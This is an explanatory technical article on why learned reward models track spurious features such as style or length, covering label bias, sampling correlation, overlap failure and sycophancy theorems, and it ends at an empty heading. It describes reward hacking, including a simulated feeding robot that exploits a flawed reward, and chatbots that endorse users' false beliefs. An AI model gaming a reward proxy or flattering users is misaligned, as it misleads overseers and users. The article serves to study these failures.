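# Confounded labels in reward modelling: how a learned reward comes to track a spurious feature

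## Reward models, labels and confounders

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system, usually a language model. It learns from labels, which are records of the outputs that people, other models or automatic checkers approved. Developers use the scores to choose among outputs or to train the system further. In both cases, they assume that a high score indicates the property the labels were meant to record.

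*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, can give high scores to wrong steps. In one example, a language model was solving a mathematics problem, and the reward model scored each step from 0 to 1. Step 3 required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, yet it scored 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. In another example, a step that wrongly equated a triangle's area with its perimeter scored 0.813. Song and colleagues found such high-scoring wrong steps in 49.5% of the error cases in their experiments.

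Their explanation is that the labels favoured certain styles of writing and the reward model learned to favour them too. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, because a reward model might also rate an impossible step highly if it is too weak at mathematics to detect the contradiction, or if its labels were wrong for reasons unrelated to style. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what a reward model estimates.

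### Training on single labels

Let X be the text to be scored, which is either a response with its prompt or a reasoning step with the problem and the steps before it. Let Y be the label, which is 1 for approved and 0 for not approved.

For mathematical reasoning, software often produces the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. A step got Y = 1 if any of the eight completions reached the known correct answer, and Y = 0 if none did. They then took a language model, replaced its word-predicting output with one that gives a single number f(X), and adjusted the model to make the cross-entropy loss small:

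loss = −Y log f(X) − (1 − Y) log(1 − f(X))

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same objective as the usual one for process reward models.

This loss is lowest on average when the model outputs, for each text x, the probability that its label is 1. Suppose labellers approve a given text 70% of the time. If the model outputs v for that text, its average loss is −0.7 log v − 0.3 log(1 − v), which is about 0.69 at v = 0.5, 0.61 at v = 0.7 and 0.76 at v = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero confirms that the minimum is at v = 0.7. Because Y is either 0 or 1, the probability that the label is 1 equals the conditional expectation E[Y|X = x], the average label among texts identical to x. The same output minimises squared error. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses this fact in a proof, on the condition that the family of models contains the true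 probabilities.

Minimising cross-entropy gives exactly E[Y|X] only if the family of models contains that function, and real families seldom do. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out that training searches a restricted family and finds only an approximate minimum. They construct a simple case where logistic regression minimises cross-entropy but gives badly wrong probabilities. Large neural networks are still often well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the items they score at 0.4 have label 1. E[Y|X] is therefore a fair idealisation of what a trained reward model outputs. But a well-calibrated model can still reproduce a bias in the labels. For example, a model that checked only whether a response was long, and then output the approval rate for long or for short responses, would be perfectly calibrated.

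E[Y|X] describes the label, which may differ from what the label was meant to record. Under the eight-completion rule, for example, suppose a step contains an error, but 36% of independent completions recover from it and reach the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight does so, and the step is labelled correct, is 1 − 0.64⁸, or about 0.97. A reward model that had learned this label perfectly would score the faulty step 0.97, even though no preference for style was involved.

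Zhang and colleagues measured how much automatic labels hurt a reward model's performance. They tested how well models found the first wrong step in a solution, and combined the accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions into one score out of 100. A model trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples averaged 40.1, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples averaged 56.5.

### Training on pairs

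For chatbots the label more often records a comparison. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and Y = 1 means that the first response won. The standard link between such choices and a score r is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set it out as follows, with x₁ and x₂ for the two texts:

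P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Equal rewards give an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better-scored response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the sum. Inverting σ shows that these differences estimate log-odds: r(x₁) − r(x₂) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p = E[Y|x₁, x₂] is the expected label for the pair. A reward model trained on pairs therefore has the same kind of target as one trained on single labels, but in log-odds. If people favour some surface feature when they compare responses, the learned reward will reflect that preference.

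### Confounders and the backdoor path

Describing the error requires two more variables. The target property T is what the label is meant to record, such as correctness, and T = 1 if the text has it. The spurious feature Z predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the target property, and Z = 1 if the text has it. Length, a confident tone and stock phrases are typical candidates for Z.

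A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even where neither affects the other. Hot weather, for example, raises both ice-cream sales and the number of people who drown. Song and colleagues treat Z as a confounder and draw a graph with three arrows. X points to Y because sound reasoning should earn a good label. Z points to X because habits of style shape the text that a model writes, and Z points to Y because labellers reward the style whether or not the reasoning is right. The graph therefore connects X and Y both directly, X → Y, and through Z, X ← Z → Y. The second connection is a backdoor path, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* defines as a path between a cause under study and its outcome that has an arrow pointing into the cause. Correlation that comes through such a path is not an effect of X on Y. The graph has no separate node for T, and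 correctness is implicit in the arrow from X to Y.

The argument depends on the arrow from Z to Y, but the support for that arrow is thin. For the claim that annotation favours certain patterns regardless of logic, Song and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, whose work mainly documents automatic labels that are wrong because completions can recover from an error or go wrong after a correct step. Song and colleagues tested two process reward models. One, Math-Shepherd, learned from labels based on completions alone, so no annotator's preferences could have affected them. The other, released by Zhang and colleagues, learned from labels on which a language-model judge also had to agree. That judge could have favoured certain patterns, but whether it did is an empirical question that the graph cannot settle.

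Z may not be a confounder at all. A confounder is a common cause, so it has to exist before its effects. A writer's habit of using formal phrases meets that condition, but the length of a finished response does not, since it is a fact about the text itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish confounders from features of the text, such as style and length, through which the text affects the reader. Their example of a confounder is the labeller's expertise. Medical experts ask specialised questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other users do, so expertise affects both the text and the label. The distinction matters little for what a reward model learns, because E[Y|X] includes the labeller's taste either way. It matters a lot for attempts to remove that taste afterwards, such as the correction Song and colleagues propose.

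### Label bias and sampling correlation

A feature can come to predict the label in two quite different ways, and papers often call both of them "spurious correlation".

Label bias occurs when, among texts with the same target property T, the label Y depends on the spurious feature Z, so that P(Y = 1|T, Z = 1) differs from P(Y = 1|T, Z = 0). For example, a teacher's marks show label bias if neatly written essays get better marks than untidy essays of the same quality.

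*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that an image classifier can fail to recognise a cow on a beach if nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass. This can happen even if every photograph has the right label. The cause is sampling correlation, in which the spurious feature Z (grass) and the target property T (a cow) occur together in the collected data, so that P(T = 1|Z = 1) differs from P(T = 1|Z = 0).

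The invented figures below show how alike the two can look. Half the texts have the feature in both cases.

| | Label bias only | Sampling correlation only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good texts, with the feature / without | 50% / 50% | 65% / 35% |
| Approval of good texts, with / without | 90% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Approval of bad texts, with / without | 40% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Overall approval, with / without | 65% / 35% | 65% / 35% |

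The feature and the label alone show the same 30-point gap in both datasets, but the training targets differ. With label bias, E[Y|X] is 0.9 for a good text that has the feature and 0.6 for an equally good one that lacks it, and a perfectly trained reward model reproduces this difference. With sampling correlation and correct labels, E[Y|X] is 1 for every good text and 0 for every bad one, so the target is exactly T. A reward model then goes wrong only where training fails to reach that target, for example because the feature is easier to detect than the property, or because some combination of feature and property never occurs in the data.

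Early research on the problem mostly studied sampling correlation. Geirhos and colleagues grouped many failures of image and language classifiers under the name "shortcut learning", in which a model learns decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. Work on agents used the term "causal confusion". *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) traces causal confusion from systems that imitate demonstrations, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward), to reward learning.

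*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic study of the reward-learning case, shows that sampling correlation can mislead a reward model without any label bias. In one task a simulated robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The researchers computed the preference labels from the true reward, but most of the example movements approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth (positive on one side, negative on the other) falls along with the actual distance. The reward model learned to rely on the signed distance. It predicted 97.6% of the preferences correctly on unseen pairs of the same kind. But a robot trained against it moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head, and succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true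 reward. The learned reward was more than twice as high for the worse robot as for the better one. High accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the target property, since test data from the same source contain the same correlation.

### Reward hacking

The feeding robot is an instance of reward hacking, a term with several definitions in use. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions (a language model is a policy for choosing words), and write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π collects. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

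J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still omits the kitchen.

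Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable, which is why they add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects their standard as too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than that starting policy did.

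Song and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a wrong step that gets a high score. This describes an error of the reward model and involves no comparison of policies. Both senses apply when a wrong step outscores a correct alternative, because switching from the correct step to the wrong one then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A score of 0.973 for an impossible condition does not show this by itself, since a correct step might have scored 0.99. A broad definition that covers the harmful cases in both senses is raising the reward-model score while the target property stays the same or declines. How often this happens depends on the reward model's error and on how hard a system searches for high scores.

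## When the expected label reduces to the presence of a feature

Song and colleagues argue that if the bias is large enough, the expected label for a text is roughly the probability that the spurious feature is present, and correctness no longer affects it. A reward model that learned such labels perfectly would be a style detector, so further training would only make the model better at detecting style. Their two-line derivation needs stronger conditions than the one they state.

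### The decomposition and its error

For a text x, let p(x) = P(Z = 1|X = x) be the probability that it has the feature. Let a₁(x) = E[Y|X = x, Z = 1] be the expected label if the feature is present, and a₀(x) = E[Y|X = x, Z = 0] the expected label if it is absent. An overall average equals the average of its parts, weighted by their probabilities, so

E[Y|X = x] = a₁(x)p(x) + a₀(x)(1 − p(x))

This is exact for any labels, biased or not. Song and colleagues then take a₁(x) to be close to 1 and a₀(x) to be close to 0. The right-hand side becomes p(x), which gives their approximation:

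E[Y|X = x] ≈ p(x)

The expected label given the text collapses to the proxy if it depends only on whether the spurious feature is present.

They don't say how good the approximation is, but a bound follows quickly. Subtracting p(x) from both sides of the exact equation gives

E[Y|X = x] − p(x) = a₀(x)(1 − p(x)) − (1 − a₁(x))p(x)

Neither of the two terms on the right can be negative, so their difference is never larger in size than the larger term. Since p(x) and 1 − p(x) are at most 1,

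|E[Y|X = x] − p(x)| ≤ max(1 − a₁(x), a₀(x))

If a₁(x) = 0.95 and a₀(x) = 0.10, for example, the expected label is within 0.10 of p(x). It is often closer, because the two errors partly cancel. At p(x) = 0.5, the expected label is 0.525, which is 0.025 above p(x).

The bound is demanding because it applies to each text separately. For a step with an error, a₁(x) is near 1 only if labellers almost always approve the step, and for a sound step, a₀(x) is near 0 only if they almost always reject it. If the approximation held for every text, correctness would have almost no influence on the label once the feature was known. Song and colleagues represent this influence in their causal graph by an arrow from the reasoning to the label, so their approximation describes the limit in which that arrow disappears.

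### Why unequal approval rates are not enough

They state a weaker premise, that annotation bias makes P(Y = 1|Z = 1) much greater than P(Y = 1|Z = 0), so annotators approve texts with the feature far more often than texts without it. Approval probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 would satisfy this premise, although 0.3 is far from 1.

A deeper problem is that these rates are averages. P(Y = 1|Z = 1) is the average of a₁(x) over the texts that have the feature. It can be 95% because labellers approve each of those texts 95% of the time, or because they always approve 95% of the texts and never approve the other 5%.

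Sampling correlation alone can produce such rates. Suppose the labels are perfect, and 95% of the texts with the feature are correct, compared with 5% of those without it. The approval rates are then 95% and 5%, but the expected label is still T(x), the text's actual correctness. A wrong text with the feature has an expected label of 0, whereas the approximation gives it 1 if the feature is obvious. The bound doesn't help here, because 1 − a₁(x) is 1 for such a text.

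When the approval rates are very lopsided, the approximation is good for most of the training data. For example, if labellers approve 95% of the texts with the feature, the average of 1 − a₁(x) over those texts is 0.05, so at most a tenth of them can have an approval probability of one half or less. The approximation can still fail completely for incorrect texts with the feature and correct texts without it, which are the texts where scoring the feature and scoring correctness lead to different choices.

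Song and colleagues attribute the unequal rates to annotation bias, which rules out perfect labels by assumption. The rates can't establish that bias, though.

Results for one of the two process reward models tested are direct evidence that it does more than detect style. Zhang and colleagues, who built the model, measured how well it found the first wrong step in a solution. On grade-school problems, it located the error in 72.0% of flawed solutions and passed 96.4% of sound ones. Its combined score averaged 73.5 out of 100 over four sets of problems. A style detector could do this only if the style changed at the step where the reasoning went wrong.

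### Ranking by the feature

A system that picks the best of several outputs uses only the order of the scores. For the feature to decide the order, a₁ and a₀ needn't be extreme. It is enough that they are the same for every text and that a₁ is greater than a₀. The decomposition then becomes

E[Y|X = x] = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀)p(x)

which rises in a straight line with p(x). If a₁ = 0.6 and a₀ = 0.5, all scores lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and the text most likely to have the feature still comes first. The error bound for these values is 0.5, so the scores may be far from p(x) while ranking texts exactly as p(x) does.

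The important part of the condition is that a₁ and a₀ are constant, meaning that once we know whether the feature is present, nothing else about the text changes its chance of approval. Values near 1 and 0 make this approximately true because they leave little room for variation, but moderate values can also satisfy the condition.

Research on learning from wrong labels provides an equivalent test in terms of the target property. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the chance of a wrong label vary from one item to the next. Let m(x) be the probability that a text like x gets rejected if it is right, and w(x) the probability that it gets approved if it is wrong. Then

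E[Y|X = x] = (1 − m(x))P(T = 1|X = x) + w(x)(1 − P(T = 1|X = x))

If m(x) + w(x) = 1, the terms with T cancel and the expected label is w(x), which means labellers approve right and wrong texts equally often. If w(x) also depends only on the feature, the expected label collapses to the proxy. Menon and colleagues assume for their results that the sum is below 1 for every item, so that each label carries some information about the truth.

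### Features that can be read off the text

Song and colleagues give style, step length and common expressions as examples of Z. A reader can check for any of these in the text, so a given text either has the feature or doesn't, and p(x) is 1 or 0.

For a text x that has the feature, a₀(x) would be the average label of texts that are identical to x but lack something x contains. No such texts exist, so a₀(x) is undefined. It also has weight zero, so the decomposition reduces to E[Y|X = x] = a₁(x) for texts with the feature and a₀(x) for texts without it. This holds for any labels, so it can't be used to detect bias. The approximation becomes the claim that nearly every text with the feature is approved and nearly every text without it is rejected.

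Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, analyse the same difficulty in a different setting. They ask, among other things, whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Answering this from existing emails requires comparing polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike, but holding the whole text fixed also fixes its politeness. This violates overlap, also called positivity, which in their setting requires that both values of the feature remain possible whatever is held fixed. In reward-model data, overlap requires every combination of target property and spurious feature to occur. Backdoor adjustment, the correction that Song and colleagues propose, has the same problem because it averages over both values of the feature for the same text.

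A feature that is part of the text can't be a confounder, so it needs a different causal graph. The graph in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has arrows from the prompt and response to two groups of factors, those that are relevant to the true reward and those that aren't, and from both groups to the predicted reward. The spurious feature is then on a path from the text to the predicted reward, with no backdoor path through it.

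If the score reflected only whether one visible feature was present, it would be close to 0 or 1. In their appendix, Song and colleagues print two more solutions as examples of reward hacking, with scores ranging from 0.519 to 0.926. These scores don't refute the account, because a model that detects its feature uncertainly, or combines several features, could produce them. The examples don't support the account either, because both solutions are correct. The first finds that the foci of the hyperbola with asymptotes y = 2x − 3 and y = 17 − 2x that passes through (4, 7) are 2√5 apart, which is right. The second ends in −256, which the appendix gives as the correct value.

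p(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if the text leaves Z uncertain, as it might when Z is whether the writer was copying a template. For visible features, Gui and Veitch hold only part of the text fixed. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the feature, a part that depends only on other properties, and a part that depends on both. They then discard the first part and compare outcomes with and without the feature among texts that agree on the rest. This works as long as the rest doesn't determine whether the feature is present. When the target property T is binary, the simplest such comparison holds only T fixed. It uses the four numbers E[Y|T = t, Z = z], which are all well defined if every combination of T and Z occurs.

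A reward model can score Z instead of T because of its labels, its own limits or the choice of training texts. It helps to distinguish these causes because they need different remedies.

### Labels that follow the feature

The expected label E[Y|X] depends only on the feature Z if, among texts with the same Z, raters approve right and wrong ones equally often. The fault is then in the training target, so a larger model or more labels of the same kind will reproduce it more faithfully.

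Human taste could cause this, but so could an automatic procedure, such as the earlier rule that marks a step correct if any of eight completions reaches the known answer. Let Z stand for an easy problem. Suppose that on easy problems 95% of completions succeed from a right step and 50% from a wrong one. The rule would then approve both kinds of step more than 99% of the time. On a very hard problem, success rates of 2% and 0.5% would give approval rates of about 15% and 4%. With these invented figures, the label depends mainly on how easy the problem is. This wouldn't push a system towards wrong steps when it compares several steps for the same problem, since the difficulty is the same for all of them, but the labels would give it little help in avoiding wrong steps.

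Real labels of this type have a related fault. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* shows that these labels vary with the model that writes the completions, although a step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model check each step in samples they had already labelled by completions, then trained another reward model on the resulting labels. This model averaged 46.5 at finding the first wrong step, against 40.1 for the model trained on completion labels. On olympiad problems the scores were 39.4 and 19.4. Since the texts were the same, the labels must account for most of the difference. This shows that the choice of labels can keep a reward model from learning correctness, but it gives no evidence that the model learned a feature of style instead.

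### Models that register only the feature

A reward model's score can also depend only on the feature Z when the labels are perfect. A neural network turns the text X into an internal representation h(X) and computes the score from that. The best score it can give is E[Y|h(X)], the average label among all texts with the same representation. If the representation records Z and nothing about T, this average is P(Y = 1|Z), the approval rate among all texts with the same value of Z.

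These are the two rates in Song and colleagues' premise, so the premise does matter for a network of this kind. In the counterexample with perfect labels, the network would give a score of 0.95 to every text with the feature and 0.05 to every text without it, so a wrong text with the feature would score higher than a right one without it.

A network may end up in this state even if it can represent T. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a small two-layer network and an artificial task in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a row of d plus and minus signs. The correct label depends on whether the first two signs differ. The third sign is the spurious feature, and it agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases. The labels contain no errors, and the network learns from fresh batches of examples.

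The third sign is easier to use because it predicts the label by itself, whereas the first two signs are informative only in combination. The network learns it first, and the weight on it grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies the common cases, in which the third sign agrees with the label, by a wide margin. Those cases then produce little error to learn from, so the rule about the first two signs stays weak. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of disagreeing cases shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the agreeing cases and to 0% on the disagreeing ones. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough for the network to learn the rule if the third sign were uninformative.

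The result depends on disagreeing cases being extremely rare. When their share stayed constant, the researchers found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, though without unlearning the third sign. Reward models are also far larger and start from language models that have already learned a good deal. The theorem therefore shows how a network can learn a simple feature in place of a complex one, but not how often this happens in practice.

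Tests of real reward models suggest that they miss some aspects of correctness, but not that they respond only to style. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models score solutions with the question removed. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model chose the best. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% with no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than correctness.

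The conclusion that the reward model scores coherence rather than correctness goes slightly too far. A solution often repeats what it needs from the question, so deleting the question leaves much of the evidence about correctness in place. The scores changed much more when the researchers kept the question but changed its numbers, so the model does compare the solution with the question when it has both. Coherence is also hard to call a spurious feature, since an incoherent proof is wrong.

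Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) tested the style explanation more directly on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model by Zhang and colleagues that Song and colleagues also studied. They had a language model rephrase solutions or make them wordier or terser without changing the mathematics. For the great majority of solutions, the score changed by less than 0.1. If the score were close to p(x), and Z were wording or length, edits that added or removed that feature should have changed the score a lot.

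The same model did badly when the content changed. When the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, it mostly kept its high scores, while Skywork's reward model typically lowered its score by about 0.8. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model's score fell by the maximum of 1 for many solutions and hardly moved for many others. The model seems to detect some errors and miss others. It may still be responding to a feature that the rewriting left intact, such as the general look of a mathematical argument, but the results count against wording and length as explanations for its mistakes.

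A reward model can favour a feature even if the labels contain no information. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment with human comparisons of chatbot responses, in which the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the labels were pure noise, and an ideal reward model would have scored all responses to a prompt equally. But the trained model's scores correlated with response length at 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels. The labellers' preferences cannot explain this correlation, so it must come from the network or its training. The effect on actual scores may be small, though. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses had already halved with 16% of the pairs swapped for one network, and with 33% for another.

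### Data that never separate the two

Suppose that every text in the training data is either right and has the feature or wrong and lacks it, and that the labels are perfect. Then a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0 on all these texts, and Song and colleagues' approximation holds exactly even though the annotation is unbiased. But E[Y|X] equals both T and Z. The two differ only on texts that never occur in the training data, so the network will learn whichever rule is easier.

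The general requirement, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call "latent positivity", is that every combination of the underlying features must have some chance of appearing. If two features are perfectly correlated, no method can separate their effects from the data alone.

The researchers illustrate this with simulated labellers, some of whom judge responses by helpfulness and some by harmlessness. Each prompt came from a set written to test one of these qualities, and the researchers varied how often a labeller's goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, the reward models did well on new examples where they also matched. On mismatched examples, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt designed to elicit harm, all three model designs scored just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The models had learned to rely on the type of prompt instead of the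 labeller's goal.

This kind of collapse can also be milder. In another of their experiments, the preference labels followed a fixed mixture of truthfulness and instruction-following, and the researchers raised the correlation between the two from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy fell slightly on new pairs from the same source, from 69.3% to 67.6%, and more on pairs where the correlation was negative, from 64.5% to 57.8%. All combinations could still occur in principle, so the drop in accuracy came from having too few informative examples.

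*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two ways overlap can fail. It may fail only in the sample, because some combinations are rare and didn't turn up. The effect can then still be worked out in principle, but estimates of it are unstable, and more texts from the same source will help. If the process that generates the texts can never produce a combination, the effect can't be worked out, however many texts are collected from that source. A reward model trained on the outputs of a single language model is at risk of this second failure if that model always writes its right answers in one style.

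Perfect correlation also makes it hard to say which feature is spurious. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other features on a chosen list. By this test, a feature that always accompanies correctness counts as relevant unless something else on the list tracks correctness. They acknowledge that length may count as relevant for this reason. The definition is deliberately cautious because preference data may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one, however many labels there are.

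### A worked example

Real data probably mix these causes, and a small model shows how they combine. Suppose that an annotator follows the feature with probability λ, approving the text if it has the feature and rejecting it otherwise. The rest of the time the annotator judges correctness without error. The expected label is then

E[Y|T = t, Z = z] = (1 − λ)t + λz

Suppose λ = 0.3 and 80% of texts with the feature are correct, compared with 40% of texts without it. The last column of the table gives the scores of a reward model whose scores depend only on the feature.

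| Text | Share among texts with the same Z | Expected label | Score from Z alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the feature | 80% | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Wrong, with the feature | 20% | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Right, without the feature | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Wrong, without the feature | 60% | 0.0 | 0.28 |

The score of 0.86 is the average of 1.0 and 0.3 with weights of 80% and 20%, and 0.28 is 40% of 0.7. These two scores are also the overall approval rates for texts with and without the feature, so labellers approve texts with the feature about three times as often. Even so, the expected label of a wrong text with the feature is 0.3, whereas the approximation would give 1. Of the 0.58 gap between the two rates, label bias contributes λ, or 0.30, and the sampling correlation contributes (1 − λ)(0.8 − 0.4), or 0.28.

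A reward model that learns the expected label exactly gives a score of 1 − λ to a correct text without the feature and λ to an incorrect text with it. At λ = 0.3, the correct text scores 0.7 and the incorrect one 0.3. They tie at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 0.6 the incorrect text scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4. Once λ exceeds one half, the model ranks every text with the feature above every text without it, and correctness decides only the order within each group. For correctness to have no effect, λ must equal 1.

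The threshold of one half agrees with a general result by Menon and colleagues. They prove that if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item and is always below one half, the best classifier for the corrupted labels is also the best for the true ones. In the example, a label is wrong with probability λ if the feature and correctness disagree, and never otherwise.

Their guarantee covers only decisions with a cut-off of one half. If a developer kept only texts that scored above 0.8, a correct text without the feature would be rejected at λ = 0.3, since it scores 0.7. Small training errors also do more damage as the bias approaches the threshold. If a model's decisions agree with the biased labels one percentage point less often than the best possible decisions do, then by their bound it could misjudge correctness in up to 2.5% of texts at λ = 0.3 and up to 10% at λ = 0.45.

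The guarantee also assumes that the learner can represent any function of the text, and may fail otherwise. The model whose score depends only on Z is an extreme case. It scores a wrong text with the feature higher than a right one without it at every value of λ, including zero, where the scores are 0.8 and 0.4.

Most reward models presumably fall between these extremes and detect correctness with some error. Suppose a model always detects the feature, classifies texts as right or wrong with 75% accuracy, and combines the two signals optimally. At λ = 0.3, a text with the feature that the model classifies as wrong still has a 57% chance of being right, because most texts with the feature are right. Its score is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3, or about 0.70. A text without the feature that the model classifies as right has a 67% chance of being right and scores about 0.47. The first text therefore scores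 higher even when both classifications are correct. The model would need about 87% accuracy to reverse the order, compared with about 71% if the labels were unbiased.

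## Pairwise comparisons and the limits of more data

Label bias carries over to preference pairs in a simple form. Suppose annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and each response appeals to them by the amount aT + bZ. Here a is the weight they give to the target property, say correctness, and b is the weight they give to the spurious feature. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

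P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(a(T₁ − T₂) + b(Z₁ − Z₂))

The reward aT + bZ reproduces these probabilities exactly, so with unlimited data, training recovers it up to a constant for each prompt. With n pairs, the estimates of a and b vary around the annotators' weights, with a spread proportional to 1/√n.

If a = 1 and b = 1.5, annotators pick a right answer over a wrong one in the same style 73% of the time. But they prefer a wrong answer with the feature to a right answer without it 62% of the time, because the log-odds are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The reward model therefore gives the wrong answer the higher score. With a hundred times as many pairs, the estimate of b is ten times as precise, but the estimate still centres on 1.5. The reversal happens whenever b exceeds a, whereas with single labels it happened when annotators followed the feature more than half the time.

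Overlap matters for pairwise comparisons too. If every pair compares a correct answer that has the feature with an incorrect answer that lacks it, we can estimate only the sum a + b from the labels, where a is the reward's weight on correctness and b is its weight on the feature.

### When the learned reward favours agreement

Real annotators don't apply the same two weights to every response. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a more general condition for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. Let Z = 1 if a response agrees with a false belief in the prompt. Such a response is wrong, and they treat the other responses as corrections, so the relevant comparison is between a wrong answer with Z = 1 and a right answer with Z = 0.

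Their measure of labeller bias covers all such mixed pairs for a given prompt, weighted by how often the starting model would write each response:

B = average of log(p/(1 − p)), where p = P(agreeing response preferred to correcting response)

If annotators follow aT + bZ, then B = b − a.

Theorem 4 of Shapira and colleagues assumes that annotators' choices fit the model used in training, such as Bradley–Terry. The average learned reward is then higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones if and only if B is positive. The proof also gives the size of this gap. With unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function, reward differences equal log-odds, so averaging them over all mixed pairs gives a gap of exactly B between the two groups' average rewards. They prove separately that the sign of the gap also determines whether weak optimisation makes a system agree more or less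 often.

B can be negative even if agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing response beats each of nine corrections with probability 0.6, and a tenth, especially convincing correction with probability 0.01. It gets 54% of the votes overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which average to −0.09, so the learned reward is on average slightly higher for correction, the opposite of what someone counting only votes would conclude.

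Theorem 5 deals with choices that no Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. Let ε be the average difference between the actual and the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

average reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

The correction comes from the slope of the log-odds curve, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) and so never exceeds 1/(δ(1 − δ)) in that range. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the reward is guaranteed to favour agreement when B is above 0.22, which corresponds to agreement winning about 56% of the time in an evenly matched set of pairs. If some pairs are as lopsided as 99 to 1, the threshold rises to 2.02, or a win rate of about 88%, so the theorem guarantees little for prompts where a few responses almost always win or lose.

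The bias concerns agreement with whoever wrote the prompt, so B can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute, and balancing the opinions in the prompts won't remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes. Annotators may like a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that if the second cause is important, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

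They also measured the reward gap in publicly available reward models. For each prompt with a false belief, they had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This doesn't show that annotators caused the gap, because a reward model that can't recognise the false claim might also prefer the agreeing answer.

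### Spurious weight without label bias

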